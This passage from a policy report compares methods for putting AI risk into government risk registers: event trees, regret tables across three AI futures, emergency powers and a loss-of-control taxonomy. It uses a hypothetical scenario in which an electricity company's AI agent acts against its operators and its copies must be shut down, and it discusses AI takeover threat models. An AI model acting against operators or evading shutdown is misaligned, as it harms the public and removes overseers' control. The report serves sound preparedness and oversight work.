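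Fixed requirements can make up for some of the missing evidence. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarine sectors, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Nobody can yet guarantee how an AI model will behave, but a regulator could require an electricity company to install switches that only a person standing next to them can operate, without having to estimate the risk first.

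### Comparing policies across many futures

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, starts from the available policies instead of the risk. Analysts list the policies, the uncertainties and the results people care about, then use a computer model to calculate how each policy performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails and try to improve the policy. The method suits deep uncertainty because experts can use the same results even if they disagree about how likely each future is. The US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a 2012 study of water supplies in the Colorado River basin, where people disagreed about future rainfall and demand.

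A small version for the electricity company needs only three futures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three common views of AI: that the current excitement is a "mirage", that AI is a powerful but "normal technology", and that it will become an "autonomous power" that people may fail to control. The table gives invented costs for each policy in each future, in billions of pounds over ten years, including damage and lost savings. A policy's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest policy for that future.

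| Policy | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give agents full control | 1 | 4 | 100 | 90 |
| Use agents but keep manual controls | 2 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Ban agents from the network | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping manual controls is the best policy in only one of the futures, but it never does very badly. If the mirage view is wrong, this policy also does best on average unless the chance of the autonomous future is above two-thirds. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can therefore agree to keep manual controls. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will become an autonomous power should prefer the ban.

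A stress test is a simpler, related method that checks one plan or institution against a few severe scenarios. American regulators tested 19 large banks in 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital, without first agreeing on the probability of a deeper recession. The British government wrote its AI scenarios for 2030 partly to test policies this way, and the foresight exercises in the Chronic Risks Analysis are similar. But neither provides a common measure of how different policies would perform.

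Much of the argument for robust policies on AI concerns resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruption. In July 2026 RAND argued that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily. In favorable futures it may mainly protect companies' profits, but in bad ones it may determine which firms and countries fare better than others. The Federation of American Scientists recommends policies that remain useful across a range of futures, and suggests asking whether evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course. Keeping the manual controls fits this advice, because the company has to do so before it knows which future it is in.

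The method's weakness is its treatment of far-fetched futures. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth future in which keeping manual controls costs £1 trillion more than a ban. The ban now has the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the new future is. The problem of tiny probabilities therefore recurs, even though nobody has stated a probability. Practitioners can reply that they don't have to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They can report the conditions under which each policy fails and let ministers judge whether those conditions are worth worrying about. That judgment still involves a rough probability, but deciding whether a condition is more likely than not is easier than deciding whether its probability is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

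Officials could also record how much they don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research center, proposes two measures for this. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 100 percent minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. For example, one expert might assign 25 percent to evidence for a catastrophe and 75 percent to evidence against it. A second might assign 0.1 percent for and 0.3 percent against, and leave the other 99.6 percent as unknown. Both could report a probability of 25 percent, because each has three times as much evidence against as for. But the catastrophe's plausibility is 25 percent for the first expert and 99.7 percent for the second.

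A register could print both measures next to the likelihood score, and a wide gap between them would be a reason to fund research. Lohn cites a study in which skeptical and concerned groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250, and suggests that imprecise wording may explain part of such disagreements. The new measures are no more objective than the likelihood score, because somebody still has to judge how strong the evidence is.

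### Preparing for failures of unknown probability

Emergency planners can start from what would break and who could fix it. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that had criticized the British register's treatment of AI, published 34 proposals for AI emergencies. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It wanted a law to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct the companies' actions and restrict access to a model during an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

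In the electricity scenario, these powers would matter within hours. The company might disconnect its own agent, but it couldn't order the developer to shut down the copies or a cloud provider to search its computers. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The government has since funded a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents, but it has not introduced the AI bill that the think tank hoped would contain these powers.

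The approach deliberately gives up some prevention. Shaffer Shane described it as accepting that more dangerous models will be in wider use than anyone would ideally want. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for doing so: controlling who builds and uses a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, so societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread. Reducing harm in this way works well for cyber attacks and power cuts, but helps much less with an AI takeover that nobody can reverse.

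Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, try to cover both. They sort loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that the American government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. The electricity scenario would probably belong here. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. These categories make recovery central to the assessment, whereas most registers don't assess it separately. But the report leaves out gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a permanent loss of control that left people alive is still hard to classify.

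Stix and colleagues argue that society is heading for a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or can get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. They expect this because AI systems will become more capable, and companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to give them access to important systems. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger a loss of control. They consider it very likely that society would face such a threat at some point even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because nobody can rule out every malfunction.

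The argument is plausible but less useful for a register than it sounds, because it gives no dates or probabilities. At a constant yearly chance of 1 percent, such a threat would become more likely than not after 69 years, and at 0.1 percent after about 690. At either rate, it is "highly unlikely" that a loss of control would never happen, but only the 1 percent rate would worry someone planning for the next decade.

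Stix and colleagues give practical advice that doesn't depend on the forecast. They tell organizations to examine where they use an AI system, which tools it can access and what it has permission to do, then remove whatever the task doesn't require. The electricity company could let its agent recommend changes but require an engineer to approve them, or give it control of one region at a time. These limits reduce the third chance in the event tree, and the company can check them without knowing the model's intentions.

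The Federation of American Scientists organizes similar advice around a formula from national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The threat in the electricity scenario is the agent's ability and tendency to do harm, the vulnerability is its access and the lack of manual controls, and the consequence is the deaths and damage. If AI doubled all three, the risk would rise eightfold. If the company halved its vulnerability, the risk would halve even if nobody could measure the threat, so planners can work on the parts they control.

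The formula fits misuse better than loss of control. A terrorist is a threat whether or not the electricity company has good locks, so threat and vulnerability are separate. But poor oversight of an AI agent is a vulnerability that can also turn the agent into a threat, as the Federation acknowledges. An analyst who scored the two separately and multiplied them might count the same weakness twice. The Federation, which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, uses the formula to sort its recommendations and doesn't depend on a numerical answer. It also rightly warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks", so emergency plans should not replace safer models.

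Other countries have started to plan this way. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted China's usual four emergency phases for AI: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In the United States, RAND researchers published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* in July 2025. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

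### What would fit in a register

| Method | Result for the electricity scenario | Place in a register |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | 0.002–0.2% within five years, if the estimates are independent | likelihood score, with the range beside it |
| Limit on tolerable risk | too high for one dam, acceptable for 1,000 dams together | a mark on the entry, after a regulator has set the limit |
| Comparison of policies | keep manual controls unless AI is very likely to become an autonomous power | planned response, after a separate study |
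| Vulnerability planning | the company needs a manual restart and the government needs power to stop the copies | scenario, owner and planned response |

Vulnerability planning is the easiest to add because registers already have fields for its results. A department could write the electricity scenario into the British register, name an owner and describe the response while leaving the likelihood blank, as Ireland does with its emerging risks. The likelihood could be estimated later with an event tree. But Murray and colleagues estimate that experts need up to a month of part-time work for one model, so a government with 95 entries would have to limit the method to a few of them.

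Setting limits on tolerable risk requires a political decision that emergency planners have no authority to make. Comparing policies requires analysts who can model costs across the whole economy, and the results may concern regulation or investment more than emergency response. A separate team should do both and could pass the results to whoever owns the register entry. Only these two methods can properly deal with human extinction or a permanent AI takeover, because there would be no recovery to plan and an event tree for either would consist mostly of guesses.

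Almost all the evidence that these methods improve decisions comes from outside AI. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modeling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, which is plausible, but those industries improved their designs, training and accident investigations at the same time. The 2009 bank stress tests provide clearer evidence, because regulators acted on the results within months. Emergency exercises have a worse record. In 2016 Exercise Cygnus exposed gaps in Britain's pandemic plans, and most of its recommendations had not been fully carried out when Covid-19 arrived.

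For AI, there is little evidence beyond a check on one reviewer. Murray and colleagues sent a cyber security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a knowledgeable reviewer can catch bad numbers in a field with plenty of past attacks. A reviewer of the electricity scenario would have no past cases to check the second step against, which is the agent's tendency to act against its operators.

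Governments could run a better test fairly cheaply. They could give one group of officials a risk matrix and another an event tree or a table of policies, ask both to divide the same budget among the same invented risks, and calculate how many lives each group would save. Invented risks have known probabilities, so there would be a right answer. The test would show which method helps officials make better use of the estimates they have, but not whether anyone can estimate the chance of losing control over AI.
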